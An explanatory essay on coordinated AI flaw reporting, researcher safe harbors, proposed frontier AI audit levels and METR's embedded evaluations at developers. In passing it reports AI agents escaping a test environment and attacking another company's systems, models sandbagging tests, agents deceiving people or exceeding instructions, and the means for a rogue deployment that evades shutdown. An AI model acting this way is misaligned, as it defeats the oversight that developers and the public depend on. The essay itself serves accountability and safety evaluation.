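Bug bounties came out of a dispute about unpaid work. In 1995 Netscape offered rewards for reports of flaws in its browser, but few companies copied it. By 2009 researchers could sell flaws to brokers and governments, and several prominent researchers said they would no longer report flaws to companies for free. Google started paying for reports of flaws in its Chrome browser in 2010, and other large companies followed.

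People who exposed security flaws faced legal threats for at least two decades. In 2001 the recording industry threatened Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, over a paper on defeating copy protection for music. Security researchers later won an exemption from the law behind that threat, Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act. In 2021 Missouri threatened to sue a reporter who had pointed out a flaw in a state website. The following year the US Justice Department announced that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research.

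Governments have since written some of these norms into law. American civilian agencies must have a disclosure policy, and the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act requires software manufacturers to adopt coordinated disclosure.

Software researchers who suspected a flaw in a program could usually get a copy, test it on their own computers and publish the results without the company's consent. But most leading AI models run on the developer's computers, and the developer can end the research by closing a researcher's account. Protection from suspension therefore matters more in AI than it did in software. The risk of suspension may also explain why so many researchers choose Meta's Llama models, which they can download.

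### The 2025 proposal for reporting flaws

Even with protection, researchers need to know whom to tell about a flaw. Nicholas Carlini, then at Google DeepMind, started out testing software for security flaws, a job with set rules about whom to notify and when. According to Freedom to Tinker, he said at the October 2024 workshop that for AI he just wrote a paper and posted it online. When a flaw was in a model that other companies had built into their products, he didn't know which of them to contact.

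In 2025 a group of 34 authors, including several from the 2024 study, proposed a system for this in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. Longpre and Appel, in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, describe four parts:

1. **A standard report.** The researcher identifies the system, records when the tests took place, describes the flaw and how to reproduce it, and names the policy it violates. For bad outputs, the report should also say how often they appear. Tags help the recipient decide how urgent the problem is.
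2. **Rules of engagement.** Each developer publishes what researchers may test and how, and promises not to take legal action unless there is evidence that they broke the rules.
3. **Flaw bounties.** Developers pay for reports, as software companies do, but include safety and trustworthiness as well as security.
4. **A Disclosure Coordination Center.** This new body would receive reports, send them to everyone who can help fix the flaw, and decide when to make them public.

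Suppose a graduate student discovers that a chatbot which normally refuses to write threatening messages will write them in one regional language. She makes 200 requests in that language and gets 60 threats. The same requests in English produce two. She tries models from three other developers and finds the same weakness in two of them, one of which anyone can download.

The system lets her complete one report instead of finding three reporting channels and filling in three different forms. She includes both rates and some sample answers, and tags the report with the language, the type of harm and the three models. She used her own accounts and sent no threats, so she has kept to the rules, and the developers have promised not to sue her.

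The center sends the report to the three developers and to companies that use their models. It could do this through subscriptions, as *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) suggests. Meta, for instance, might sign up for every report tagged with one of its Llama models. The center sets a publication date 90 days away.

One developer reproduces the result within a week, adds a filter and pays the student a bounty. Another needs to retrain its model and asks for 30 more days. The center has seen no sign that anyone is exploiting the flaw, so it agrees. The developer of the downloadable model can correct its next version but can't recall the copies people already have, so it warns the companies that host them. After 120 days the center publishes the report and the student publishes her paper, leaving out the exact wording that worked best because the old copies are still in use.

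The center's decision is hard because refusing the extension leaves one company's users exposed when the paper appears, but granting extensions too easily brings back the delays that led to full disclosure in the 1990s.

### Where AI differs from software

Some security specialists think the comparison with software security is close. Casey Ellis, who founded the bounty company Bugcrowd, told the workshop that finding flaws in AI is very similar to finding them in software. Lauren McIlvenny, who works on AI security at CERT's parent institute, said that ordinary secure programming would have prevented about half the vulnerabilities she had seen in AI systems. Her estimate covers both the model and the programs around it. The comparison works best for those programs, and its difficulties mostly concern the model's behaviour.

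A model can respond differently to the same request, and people expect it to make some mistakes. Cattell and colleagues give the example of a spam filter, where a report of an easy, repeatable way around the filter is valuable but a report of one missed email is nearly useless. Even thousands of missed emails may require only new training data. Reports can also mislead. If someone tries 500 prompts and submits only the five that went wrong, a failure rate of 1 per cent looks like 100 per cent.

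The 2025 proposal deals with this by asking for failure rates. Cattell and colleagues would also let a developer reject a report on statistical grounds, and let the researcher appeal to an independent panel, which could examine the developer's confidential data and settle the dispute privately. Statistics won't settle every case, though, because some outputs are unacceptable even once.

Many flaws also have no simple fix. A programmer can often correct a faulty line of code, but an AI developer may have to retrain a model or restrict its use, and the problem can return in the next version. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the AI testing nonprofit Humane Intelligence, told the workshop that evaluators often can't identify how a harm arises, which makes it hard to prevent. Cattell and colleagues suggest that developers keep the examples from each accepted report and automatically test later versions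 against them. These tests would show whether a flaw had returned, but they wouldn't help a developer who had no remedy. A 90-day deadline also puts less pressure on a company if nobody knows how to fix the problem in that time.

Flaws can transfer between models, as the student's did. Software has a similar problem because many programs share components, and CERT has long experience coordinating several companies at once. With AI it is harder to know who is affected, because companies often build models into their products without telling the public. Longpre and Appel accept that transferable flaws make it riskier to report before a fix exists. They propose the center to address this, but the more companies it tells, the more likely the flaw is to leak.

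The hardest problem is deciding what counts as a flaw. The CVE programme defines one fairly clearly, as a weakness that someone can exploit to damage a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability. A biased or offensive answer usually damages none of these, and people disagree about which answers are biased. Cattell and colleagues would define a flaw as unexpected behaviour outside the purpose and limits that the developer set out in each model's card.

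This gives a panel a definite standard to apply, but it rewards developers who promise little. Cattell and colleagues contrast Meta's detailed model card for Llama 2 with the card from Mistral, a French developer, which they consider too incomplete for the process. They would require a full card and add a "common use" clause, under which flaws in any sufficiently common use of a model would count even if the developer had never mentioned that use. Both remedies depend on developers agreeing to let outsiders overrule them, which Cattell and colleagues expect to be controversial.

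### What had changed by late 2026

In July 2023, AI companies promised the White House that they would encourage outsiders to find and report problems. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in March 2024 asking for safe harbors. Almost a year later, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) called progress on the White House promise uneven and found that still no major developer offered comprehensive protection.

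Researchers also tried to change the law. Every three years the Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions from Section 1201, on the advice of the head of the US Copyright Office. In 2023 Jonathan Weiss petitioned for one to cover research on bias in generative AI. The request grew to cover "trustworthiness" research in general, including work on sexually explicit or copyright-infringing output, according to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*.

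The Librarian of Congress refused the proposed exemption in October 2024. Shira Perlmutter, who headed the Copyright Office, agreed that the research mattered but said the researchers' difficulties came from companies' control of their platforms, not from Section 1201. Alger (2024) reported in *US Copyright Office states common AI research does not violate DMCA* that the office also clarified that common AI research techniques don't violate the section. The Hacking Policy Council welcomed the clarification, which removed one legal fear. But copyright law had never stopped a company from closing an account, so the decision left researchers dependent on the companies' own promises.

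In January, HackerOne (2026), which runs bounty programmes for other organisations, launched the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a standard promise that those organisations can adopt. Organisations that adopt it treat good-faith AI research as authorised, agree not to take legal action, and grant limited exemptions from their terms of service. They also support researchers if somebody else sues over the authorised work. The promise covers only AI systems that the organisation owns or controls, so a company that builds a product on another developer's model can't authorise tests of the model itself.

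The framework fixes one of the main faults the 2024 study found. A company can't decide alone that a researcher acted in bad faith, and it can't withdraw protection afterwards. The framework is closer to a legal safe harbor than a technical one, since it doesn't expressly promise to keep accounts open. Each organisation also has to opt in to it, whereas HackerOne switches on its older safe harbor for software research by default in new programmes. Anthropic is a HackerOne customer, but that alone doesn't show that it has opted in.

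HackerOne's *Safe Harbor* guide explains how the company hopes a norm will form. Organisations that adopt the safe harbor promise get a badge on their programme page, and researchers may prefer to work for them. As more join, HackerOne expects customers and perhaps regulators to demand it from other organisations. In Bicchieri's terms, the badge would show companies what others do, and the preferences of researchers and customers would show them what others expect.

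Developers' reporting channels have changed less than proposed in 2025. Some bounties now cover more than security. In August 2024, for example, Anthropic announced that it was expanding a model safety bounty. But Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and found that the main forms at Anthropic and Google, and OpenAI's bounty form, covered only vulnerabilities. OpenAI had a separate form for harmful content, and Google also sent reports of content violations elsewhere.

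Only three of the 12 systems accepted anonymous reports. The forms ranged from seven fields in OpenAI's bounty programme to 53 in a system run by MITRE, the nonprofit that manages the CVE list. Many AI researchers didn't know the developers' channels existed. The survey also found little evidence that developers shared reports with competitors whose models might have the same flaw.

FLARE-AI is the closest thing so far to the proposed reporting system. It is a free website where a researcher fills in one form, with as few as six required answers, and sends the report to the developers, security agencies and databases they choose. Early in the form, researchers indicate whether the flaw involves child sexual abuse material. If it does, the site directs them to the proper authorities, because even submitting the evidence could be a crime. Its creators consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations,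 including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and CERT, and several organisations agreed to receive its reports.

The site does only part of what the proposed center would do. It delivers reports, but the recipients still have to arrange any joint deadline and decide what to publish. It was running as a demonstration in 2026, and its creators had not yet measured whether it led to more reports or faster fixes.

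In August 2026 the Open Secure AI Alliance, an industry group whose members include Nvidia, Cisco and Hugging Face, proposed a confidential channel for organisations to report AI security incidents and near misses. The alliance would analyse the reports and notify those affected, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026). The channel would do part of the center's work for companies that already have something to report, but independent researchers would still need a developer's permission to look for problems in its systems.

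## The view that AI needs an auditing profession, as finance has

A researcher with a safe harbor can report what a model does when she uses it, but she can't see the models a developer keeps for its own staff, find out how well it guards its weights, or confirm that it ran the safety tests in its system card. Supporters of auditing think someone outside the company has to check these things too. They want trained auditors to examine the company's private evidence, keep it confidential, and publish a conclusion that everyone else can rely on.

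Shareholders similarly rely on an auditor to examine a company's bank records, which they never see, and to state publicly whether the accounts give a fair picture.

*Frontier AI Auditing* argues that outsiders will learn less and less from public products. Developers may use their most dangerous systems only internally, or offer versions with fewer safeguards to selected customers. They already withhold some details of how models might help people build weapons, because publishing those details could help people do so. More capable models may also deliberately underperform in tests, and evaluators may not notice this from the answers alone.

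### From verifiable claims to a plan for audits

By 2020 more than 80 AI organisations had published principles for developing AI, but outsiders could rarely tell whether the organisations followed them. In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) urged developers to make "verifiable claims", which are statements specific enough for evidence to support or disprove. They pointed out that people board aircraft because of the technology, laws and institutions behind airline safety, not because of the manufacturer's publicity about it.

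One of Brundage and colleagues' ten recommendations concerned auditing, but they asked only for a task force to study how to conduct and fund audits. Developers have good reasons to protect trade secrets and personal data, but they can also use those reasons to avoid scrutiny. An auditor with privileged and secure access could check a developer's claims without making the secrets public. Brundage and colleagues described four possible arrangements without choosing one: an independent body that the government empowers to punish offenders, a system run entirely by government agencies, private expert organisations, or internal auditors whose company publishes some of their results. They doubted that a general licence for AI auditors was feasible, since AI methods and uses vary so much, and thought a licence for one specialism might work better.

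Three years later, Anderljung and colleagues wrote that outside scrutiny would need access, a searching attitude, proportionality to the risk, independence, resources and expertise. They wanted at least six months of outside scrutiny or red teaming before the launch of a frontier model, far longer than any evaluator mentioned so far has had.

*Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026, turned these ideas into a detailed plan. Its lead author, Miles Brundage, had also led the 2020 paper while at OpenAI. Several of his 2026 co-authors worked for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which could expect more work if companies adopted the plan.

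### What the auditors would examine

The proposal covers companies whose general-purpose models are no more than a year behind the best available. An auditor would verify each company's claims and evaluate its systems and conduct against its own safety policies, the law and industry best practice.

Four kinds of risk are in scope:

- **Misuse**, such as cyberattacks or fraud.
- **Unintended behaviour**, for example a system that permanently deletes important files.
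- **Information security**, including theft of the weights or of users' data.
- **Social effects on users**, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot or encouragement of self-harm.

The plan leaves out slower changes to society, such as people losing skills that they hand over to AI.

Most third-party evaluations today assess a single model. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes assessing the whole company, because an accurate finding about one part can mislead people about the rest. Auditors might approve a company's main chatbot while its staff use a more capable model with wider permissions. They might test a model whose filters the company relaxes a week later. A model that refuses dangerous requests in conversation may still do harm when it controls other software, and a company with a well-defended public interface may store its weights carelessly. Auditors would therefore examine the company's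 models and security systems, what computing hardware it has and how it uses that hardware, and how its managers make decisions.

### Four levels of assurance

Auditors can't check everything, so under the proposal they would state how much confidence their conclusion deserves. It defines four AI Assurance Levels, and each higher level relies less on the company's word. The proposal's cost figures are rough estimates.

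| Level | Time | What auditors can see | What they could still miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of the model through an interface, with filters on or off; its chain of thought; some internal documents | Abilities that are hard to draw out; anything the company hides | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2. Moderate | Several months or more | Some of the model's internals; samples of training and test logs; records of decisions; staff from several departments | Problems outside the samples; undisclosed models; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
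| 3. High | Several years | All models, including weights; full logs and training data; any system, process or decision | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| 4. Very high | Continuous | All of the above, plus tamper-evident records and inspections at short notice by several independent teams | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

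The lower two levels can catch errors and sloppy work but will probably miss deliberate fraud. The top level draws on arms control, where each side assumes the other will cheat if it can. The paper suggests the United States and China might need audits at this level to trust each other's compliance with shared safety standards.

*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that every frontier developer have a level 1 audit, and that those with the most advanced models aim to reach level 2 soon. It counts METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risks among the first level 1 audits. It projected that auditors would be ready for level 2 by the middle of 2026. Audits at levels 3 and 4, which would catch a dishonest company, don't exist yet, but the paper projected that they might become possible during 2027 if significant investment began soon.

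### One claim at three levels

Suppose a system card states, "We tested this model for dangerous capabilities without its safeguards."

At level 1, an auditor has a few weeks. She gets several versions of the model through an interface, switches off the filters that screen prompts and answers, and runs her own private set of dangerous tasks. She reads documents the company has selected, interviews a few important employees, and obtains a written statement that the company ran its tests the same way.

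She can now report that the version she received completes tasks that the public product refuses, and that she saw nothing that contradicts the claim. She still relies on the company's word for most of that claim. The model may have kept some of its training to refuse, so switching off the filters may have removed only part of its protection. The company may have run its own tests on an earlier, weaker version. It may also have run them five times and reported the most reassuring result.

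At level 2, auditors could remove every safeguard themselves and repeat a sample of the company's tests. This would expose many careless or selective reports, but the auditors would still be assuming that the samples were typical and that nobody had forged the logs.

A level 3 audit would start from the company's complete records. The auditors would find the test run in the logs and check it against records of the company's computer use, which should show a job of the right size at the right time. They would compare the tested model's weights with the launched model's, study the model's internals for signs that it was holding back, and read staff messages to learn whether anyone discarded an awkward result. They could interview anyone they chose. After launch, automatic monitoring would alert them if the company changed the model, and the certificate would be suspended until they had reviewed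 the change.

Auditors could then state that the company ran these tests on this model, with every safeguard removed, and reported all the results. That is much stronger than stating that nothing contradicts the claim. It still would not show that the tests were any good, so the proposal has auditors evaluate a company's methods as well as its honesty.

### Three layers of audit

A developer's audit can't cover everything that other companies build with its model. *A Blueprint for Auditing Generative AI* (Mökander, Curl and Kshirsagar, 2024) divides auditing into three layers, each of which examines a different subject and requires different access.

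A **governance audit** examines how the developer manages risk, who is responsible for what, and whether the developer has documented its choices in building the model. Auditors need the most access at this layer, including to staff and premises.

A **model audit** takes place after the main training and before anyone adapts the model to a product. It covers at least the model's performance, its response to unexpected inputs, and how easily someone could extract private training data from it. The auditors need the same access to the model and its training data as the developers, but don't need to see how the company runs.

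An **application audit** examines a product that uses the model. Auditors ask whether the product's purpose is lawful and fits the uses the developer intended, and then study its effects on people before and after launch. They usually need only ordinary access through the interface.

The layers depend on one another. If a company uses a model to rank job applicants, for example, the application auditor can check whether hiring is among the uses the developer had to state for the governance audit, and whether the company has allowed for a weakness found in the model audit, such as poor handling of some dialects. If the product still marks down speakers of those dialects, its records go back to the developer, and the next governance audit checks whether the developer acted on them.

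Mökander and colleagues would require the first two kinds of audit for all developers of generative AI models and use application audits more selectively. The 2026 proposal combines the first two kinds in its audit of the company and leaves out businesses that only use somebody else's model. This scope suits the proposal's concern with weapons, theft and loss of control, which originate largely with developers. But auditors can properly judge unlawful discrimination only in the finished product, because what counts as unlawful depends on the country and the decision being made.

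### Boiler inspectors and accountants

Private inspection of dangerous technology is much older than computing. In 1865 a steam boiler exploded at a brewery in Mannheim, in south-western Germany. The next year boiler owners in the region founded an association whose engineers inspected its members' boilers. Owners elsewhere in Germany did the same, and governments came to accept the associations' inspections in place of their own. The associations later began inspecting other machines and became the TÜV organisations that test cars and industrial equipment today.

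In this example, which appeals to supporters of AI auditing, an industry paid for outside inspection because accidents threatened all its members. *Frontier AI Auditing* makes the same argument with an example from the food industry. After the 2008 scandal over contaminated Chinese milk, customers distrusted other producers too, for years.

But the boiler owners had advantages that AI companies lack. An engineer could measure the pressure a boiler withstood, and the boiler would be much the same at the next inspection. Members also avoided official inspections, so they had a reason to join besides fear of explosions.

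Financial audit is the closer model, since it deals with confidential records and public claims. It grew in the nineteenth century as investors put money into distant businesses, notably American railways. In the United States the profession largely regulated itself until 2002. Accountants wrote the auditing standards, and the big firms reviewed one another's work.

This system failed at Enron, an energy company that hid its debts and went bankrupt in December 2001. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, was one of the world's five largest accounting firms. Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting, so Andersen risked losing a lot of money if it upset Enron. It also sometimes audited work it had helped design. Anderljung and colleagues add that the auditing standards were formulaic and that the committee overseeing the auditors lacked expertise and resources.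 Andersen's staff destroyed Enron documents, and the firm collapsed in 2002.

Congress responded that year with the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, which barred auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to companies they audit and made executives vouch personally for their companies' accounts. It also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which sets auditing standards and can punish audit firms. The board inspects the largest firms every year and most others at least once every three years.

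Economists could test whether these inspections help because some foreign governments kept the board's inspectors out. In *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?*, Phillip Lamoreaux (2016) compared foreign auditors the board could inspect with those it couldn't, all with clients on American stock exchanges. The auditors subject to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might not survive and to report serious weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulating profits.

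This is encouraging, though auditors may be giving more warnings partly to protect themselves. Bad habits have also persisted in the profession despite inspection. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, the board's inspectors have repeatedly found carelessness and a box-ticking approach that can miss larger problems. Audits in general also have a poor record of detecting deliberate fraud, though the public tends to assume that an audit rules it out.

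### Who would do the work

The most immediate obstacle is a shortage of people. *Frontier AI Auditing* estimates that the specialised nonprofits and government institutes that evaluate frontier AI probably employ only a few hundred people full time. METR had 21 to 50 staff, Apollo Research had 15 to 20, and the UK AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff. With help from universities and large professional firms, these organisations could probably provide broad coverage at the lower levels, but they could not soon audit every frontier developer at the highest level.

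No single organisation has all the skills either. An audit may need experts in biology, computer security and corporate management, so the proposal has a lead auditor hire specialists and take responsibility for the result. An accreditation programme would certify basic competence in AI systems, audit methods and ethics, with further certificates in fields such as biosecurity. People without a certificate could still do limited technical work, so graduate students and academics could contribute while they trained. This resembles the narrower licence that Brundage and colleagues suggested in 2020.

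A professional body has begun to form. In December 2025 eight organisations, including METR, Transluce, SecureBio and the research institute RAND, founded the AI Evaluator Forum to agree on shared standards. Its first standard, AEF-1, covers matters such as who carried out an evaluation, what access they had, and what the developer stopped them from publishing. The forum can set expectations for evaluators, but nobody outside it inspects its members' work, which was also true of the accounting profession before Enron.

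*Frontier AI Auditing* therefore proposes an overseer like the PCAOB. It would be a nonprofit, so it could pay more than a government agency, but a government would have the final say over its standards. It would inspect audits, perhaps by having a second team repeat them, and could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. To prevent capture, people from outside both AI and auditing would hold a significant share of its board seats, and several governments might share the power to appoint and remove members. Until lawmakers create such a body, the paper relies on pressure from customers, investors and insurers.

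Auditors may also refuse the riskiest work. A small nonprofit could face a ruinous lawsuit if its honest report caused a developer's share price to fall. The proposal would give auditors who follow good practice some legal protection, but it includes a warning that careless drafting could leave neither the auditor nor the developer liable when something goes wrong.

### Auditing without agreed standards

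Financial auditors check a company's books against detailed accounting rules. *Frontier AI Auditing* concedes that AI has no accepted set of criteria detailed enough for the audits it describes. Auditors could judge a company against its own policies, but then a company with weak policies would pass easily. Some of the qualities auditors would have to measure are also vague. Mökander and colleagues ask, for example, what it would mean for a model to score seven out of ten for robustness.

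They respond by separating two kinds of audit. A compliance audit compares a system with fixed rules, which works for a product that has to obey employment law. In a risk audit, the auditor asks open questions about what could go wrong, which suits developers and models whose uses nobody can list in advance. Anderljung and colleagues go further and suggest that outside evaluators of frontier models may have more in common with scientists than with auditors, because they have to discover new dangers as well as compare a system with best practice.

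This is a serious challenge to the analogy with finance, though it affects some audits more than others. An auditor can find out whether a company tested a model without its safeguards even if there is no industry standard, but she needs one to decide whether the company tested it enough. Auditors could therefore begin by checking factual claims, if developers make claims precise enough to check. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, companies' claims about how well their safeguards work are often too vague to verify. If auditors checked only precise claims, developers would have a reason to make fewer of them.

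### Systems that change after the audit

Companies publish audited accounts once a year, but an AI developer can change a model's instructions, filters or tools in an afternoon, so an accurate audit may become misleading within days. Some developers have updated a model while evaluators were testing it, or substituted a weaker one without notice when their computers were overloaded.

Under the 2026 proposal, the faster something changes, the more often it would be checked. Auditors would review slow-changing matters such as management and safety culture once or twice a year. A new model or a serious incident would trigger a fresh review, and software would monitor the public interface continuously. Each certificate would list the conditions it depended on and lapse when they changed.

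This is a sensible design, but much of it doesn't work yet. Nobody has settled how large a change should trigger a new audit. Some techniques may detect from outside that a developer has changed a model's weights, but researchers have hardly studied whether these techniques can detect new filters or instructions. Extensive monitoring begins only at level 3. A level 1 audit, the kind auditors can already perform, describes a system at one moment, so it should carry a date.

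### Audits as ritual

The sociologist of accounting Michael Power made a more general criticism in *The Audit Society* (1997). In Britain, auditing had spread from company accounts to hospitals, universities and much of the public sector. Power argued that auditors often inspected an organisation's internal controls instead of its work. Organisations learned to produce the records auditors wanted, and audits, which he called "rituals of verification", reassured the public whether or not the work had improved.

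An AI developer could easily fall into this pattern by keeping careful minutes of its safety meetings and training its models to do well on the tests auditors use. Anderljung and colleagues give the example of Volkswagen, which designed cars to meet emissions limits only while regulators were testing them.

*Frontier AI Auditing* addresses the danger that audits become a ritual. It recommends that auditors choose their own methods, keep their test questions from the company and widen an inquiry when they find something odd. Red teaming would remain part of the work, since people trying to break a system are less likely to check only its paperwork. The paper also proposes measuring whether different auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence. An overseer is a weaker safeguard against ritual, because it could end up checking only the auditors' paperwork.

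The proposal makes ritual audits harder to detect because auditors would tell a company about problems and could let it fix them before publishing. Most published conclusions would therefore probably be favourable. Fixing the problems is good for safety, but the public would be guaranteed only a summary of the audit's scope, level and conclusions. Readers couldn't tell a thorough audit that led to major repairs from a lenient one that found nothing. Auditors could show the difference by also publishing, in general terms, what they found and what the company changed.

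## The view that norms should grow from evaluators working inside companies

Auditors need criteria, and AI doesn't yet have detailed ones. Some evaluators and developers think these should be developed by doing assessments. They argue that nobody can write good rules beforehand, because outsiders have to spend time inside a developer to learn which records matter, whom to interview, and which secrets the company really needs to keep. In their view, a developer and an evaluator should agree on some terms, do the assessment, and publish the terms along with the findings. The next evaluator can then ask for terms at least as good, and a developer that offers worse ones will have to explain why.

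The most ambitious version of this approach uses an embedded evaluator, a member of an outside organisation who works inside a developer with nearly the same access as its staff. This access lets her investigate things she didn't know about when she signed the contract. Similarly, in the nuclear industry, experienced staff from other operators review a plant from the inside.

Supporters also want to assess companies at regular intervals, whether or not a launch is coming. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) argues that this is a much more promising way to assess misalignment (roughly, models acting against their developers' intentions) than the usual test of a single model at launch, because the developer's staff may already have been using it by then.

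Some people support both this view and auditing, which differ mainly in when standards are set. *Frontier AI Auditing* set out levels for auditors to work towards, while under this view standards would develop from a series of actual assessments.

### From reading drafts to working on site

Outside testing before launch grew after GPT-4. By the time of GPT-5 in 2025, it covered long autonomous tasks, deception, laboratory planning and cyberattacks, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing*. METR took part in many such tests, but some agreements required it to submit its reports to the company for approval.

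METR next reviewed a company's own reasoning. In 2025 Anthropic wrote a report arguing that the risk of its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models sabotaging people's work was very low but not negligible. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) records that Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts, so METR could see what would be withheld from the public.

In early 2026 a METR researcher spent three weeks working inside Anthropic, testing the systems the company uses to monitor its AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with software tools). An Anthropic employee had suggested the exercise, and METR said it hoped to arrange similar work elsewhere. In October METR reported the results of a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, carried out with a researcher from the nonprofit Redwood Research.

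This is a fair example of how supporters expect a norm to grow. One company tried something, METR described it publicly, and a competitor allowed much the same thing about seven months later. The first case gave METR and OpenAI a specific arrangement to copy, including a timeline for the work.

### The first Frontier Risk Report

The largest trial of the approach so far is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. METR wanted to know whether the agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents that runs on its own without human knowledge or permission.

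A summary of the report, URIBurner's *AI Safety Assessment* (2026), divides the work into four stages:

1. **Gathering information, from late February to mid-March.** Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the model's raw chain of thought. It also answered a detailed questionnaire about what its models could do, how its staff used them and how it monitored that use.
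2. **Evaluations and private reports, from early March to early April.** METR tested the models and sent each company a private report with results, analysis and tentative recommendations.
3. **Approving disclosures, in April.** Each company reviewed the non-public information about itself and decided what METR could reveal.
4. **The public report, from late April to mid-May.** METR combined the approved material with public evidence and its own tests of public models. The companies saw a draft about a week before publication but had no right to approve it.

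METR sorted its evidence under means, motive and opportunity, as in a criminal case. To assess means, it used six sets of benchmark tasks and eight open-ended challenges, including one to hack METR's own systems. To assess motive, it looked at past incidents in which agents had deceived people or exceeded their instructions, including some that companies had reported to METR privately. Opportunity depended on the companies' safeguards.

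METR concluded that agents in February and March 2026 plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but could not have made it robust enough to survive a determined effort by the company to shut it down. METR expected this to change substantially within months as models improved.

No single company could have reached that conclusion about the whole group, since each knew only its own models and practices. METR also said its access let it put a limit on the risk without the caveats earlier projects had needed.

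### What the companies could remove

METR opens the public report by stating that, except where noted, no company removed anything important to the report's conclusions. This redaction statement lets readers know whether METR, which saw the removed material, thinks it matters. If a company had removed something important, METR would have "qualified" the statement, a term financial auditors also use when they can't fully endorse a company's accounts.

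Suppose a company redacts the number of agents it runs. If METR would reach the same conclusion for any plausible number, its statement can stand. If the conclusion depends on the number, METR has to tell readers that something important is missing, even though it can't say what, so that they know to trust the conclusion less.

The method relies on METR's judgment. METR acknowledged that companies had removed several interesting details that supported its main claims, and that it hadn't noted each removal because it considered none important enough to mention. It also set a fairly high bar for disputing redactions, and in some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. It tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

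A more serious problem was that any company could leave the pilot before approving the disclosures, and METR would then have treated it as if it had never taken part. Readers therefore can't tell whether a fifth company dropped out, and a company with alarming results would have had the most reason to. The report is good evidence about the four companies that stayed, but it doesn't show that the whole industry accepts this kind of scrutiny.

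METR published these limits itself and said the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability. It still considered the terms better than before because the companies couldn't block the report, and it asked for clearer disclosure rules next time. It tentatively planned to repeat the process late in the year, and its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists a second exercise covering August to October 2026.

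### The promises of September 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face's systems. Two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated, but Mother Jones reported that they had only six days on site, over three visits. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than human researchers'.

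The attack made embedded evaluation a public issue. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Among other controls on AI development, he proposed giving independent evaluators permanent access to developers, and he named METR as a suitable choice, as Infobae reported in *Quién está detrás de METR* (2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded on 12 September with a matching promise of "employee-like access" for evaluators.

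At the end of the month, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. They promised to work with independent external auditors or evaluators, but the agreement is voluntary.

The Accord and the two chief executives' promises set different standards. A company could keep the Accord's promise by hiring an outside auditor for a narrow job, whereas an evaluator with employee-like access should be able to look around, talk to people and decide what needs more attention.

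OpenAI also published its own expectations for evaluators in September. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, they consisted of four areas to test and seven principles, including that the company should have time to fix problems before publication.

Evaluators and developers then had to agree on contracts. Reuters reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic became more open as they went on, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

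On 14 October, while talks like these were under way, METR published the terms it wanted. It asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, permit timely publication, and be open about redactions and limits on access. It proposed to study three subjects in particular: whether training might hide signs of worse misalignment, whether internal agents could do serious harm without being caught, and how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. For experiments on unreleased models, it thought evaluators should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions.

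### Anthropic lets METR in

The next day Anthropic announced that it had begun giving METR employee-like access. The company explained in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it wanted to be publicly accountable but couldn't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of the information would help malicious people and some was commercially sensitive. Evaluators would see much of this information privately and publish their evidence and reasoned conclusions.

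Anthropic gave six METR employees company computers, office space and internal tools roughly equivalent to those of its own risk assessment teams. Its staff may talk to them as they would to a colleague working on alignment risk. The METR employees may not access customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026).

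Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions, but only in narrow categories defined in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed. In the spring pilot, by contrast, companies could remove any non-public information about themselves.

METR has the highest of three tiers of access. Evaluators in the middle tier get more information than those in the lowest and can publish without Anthropic's approval, subject to redactions they can dispute. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need approval to publish. SecureBio is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and publication rights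 after the review.

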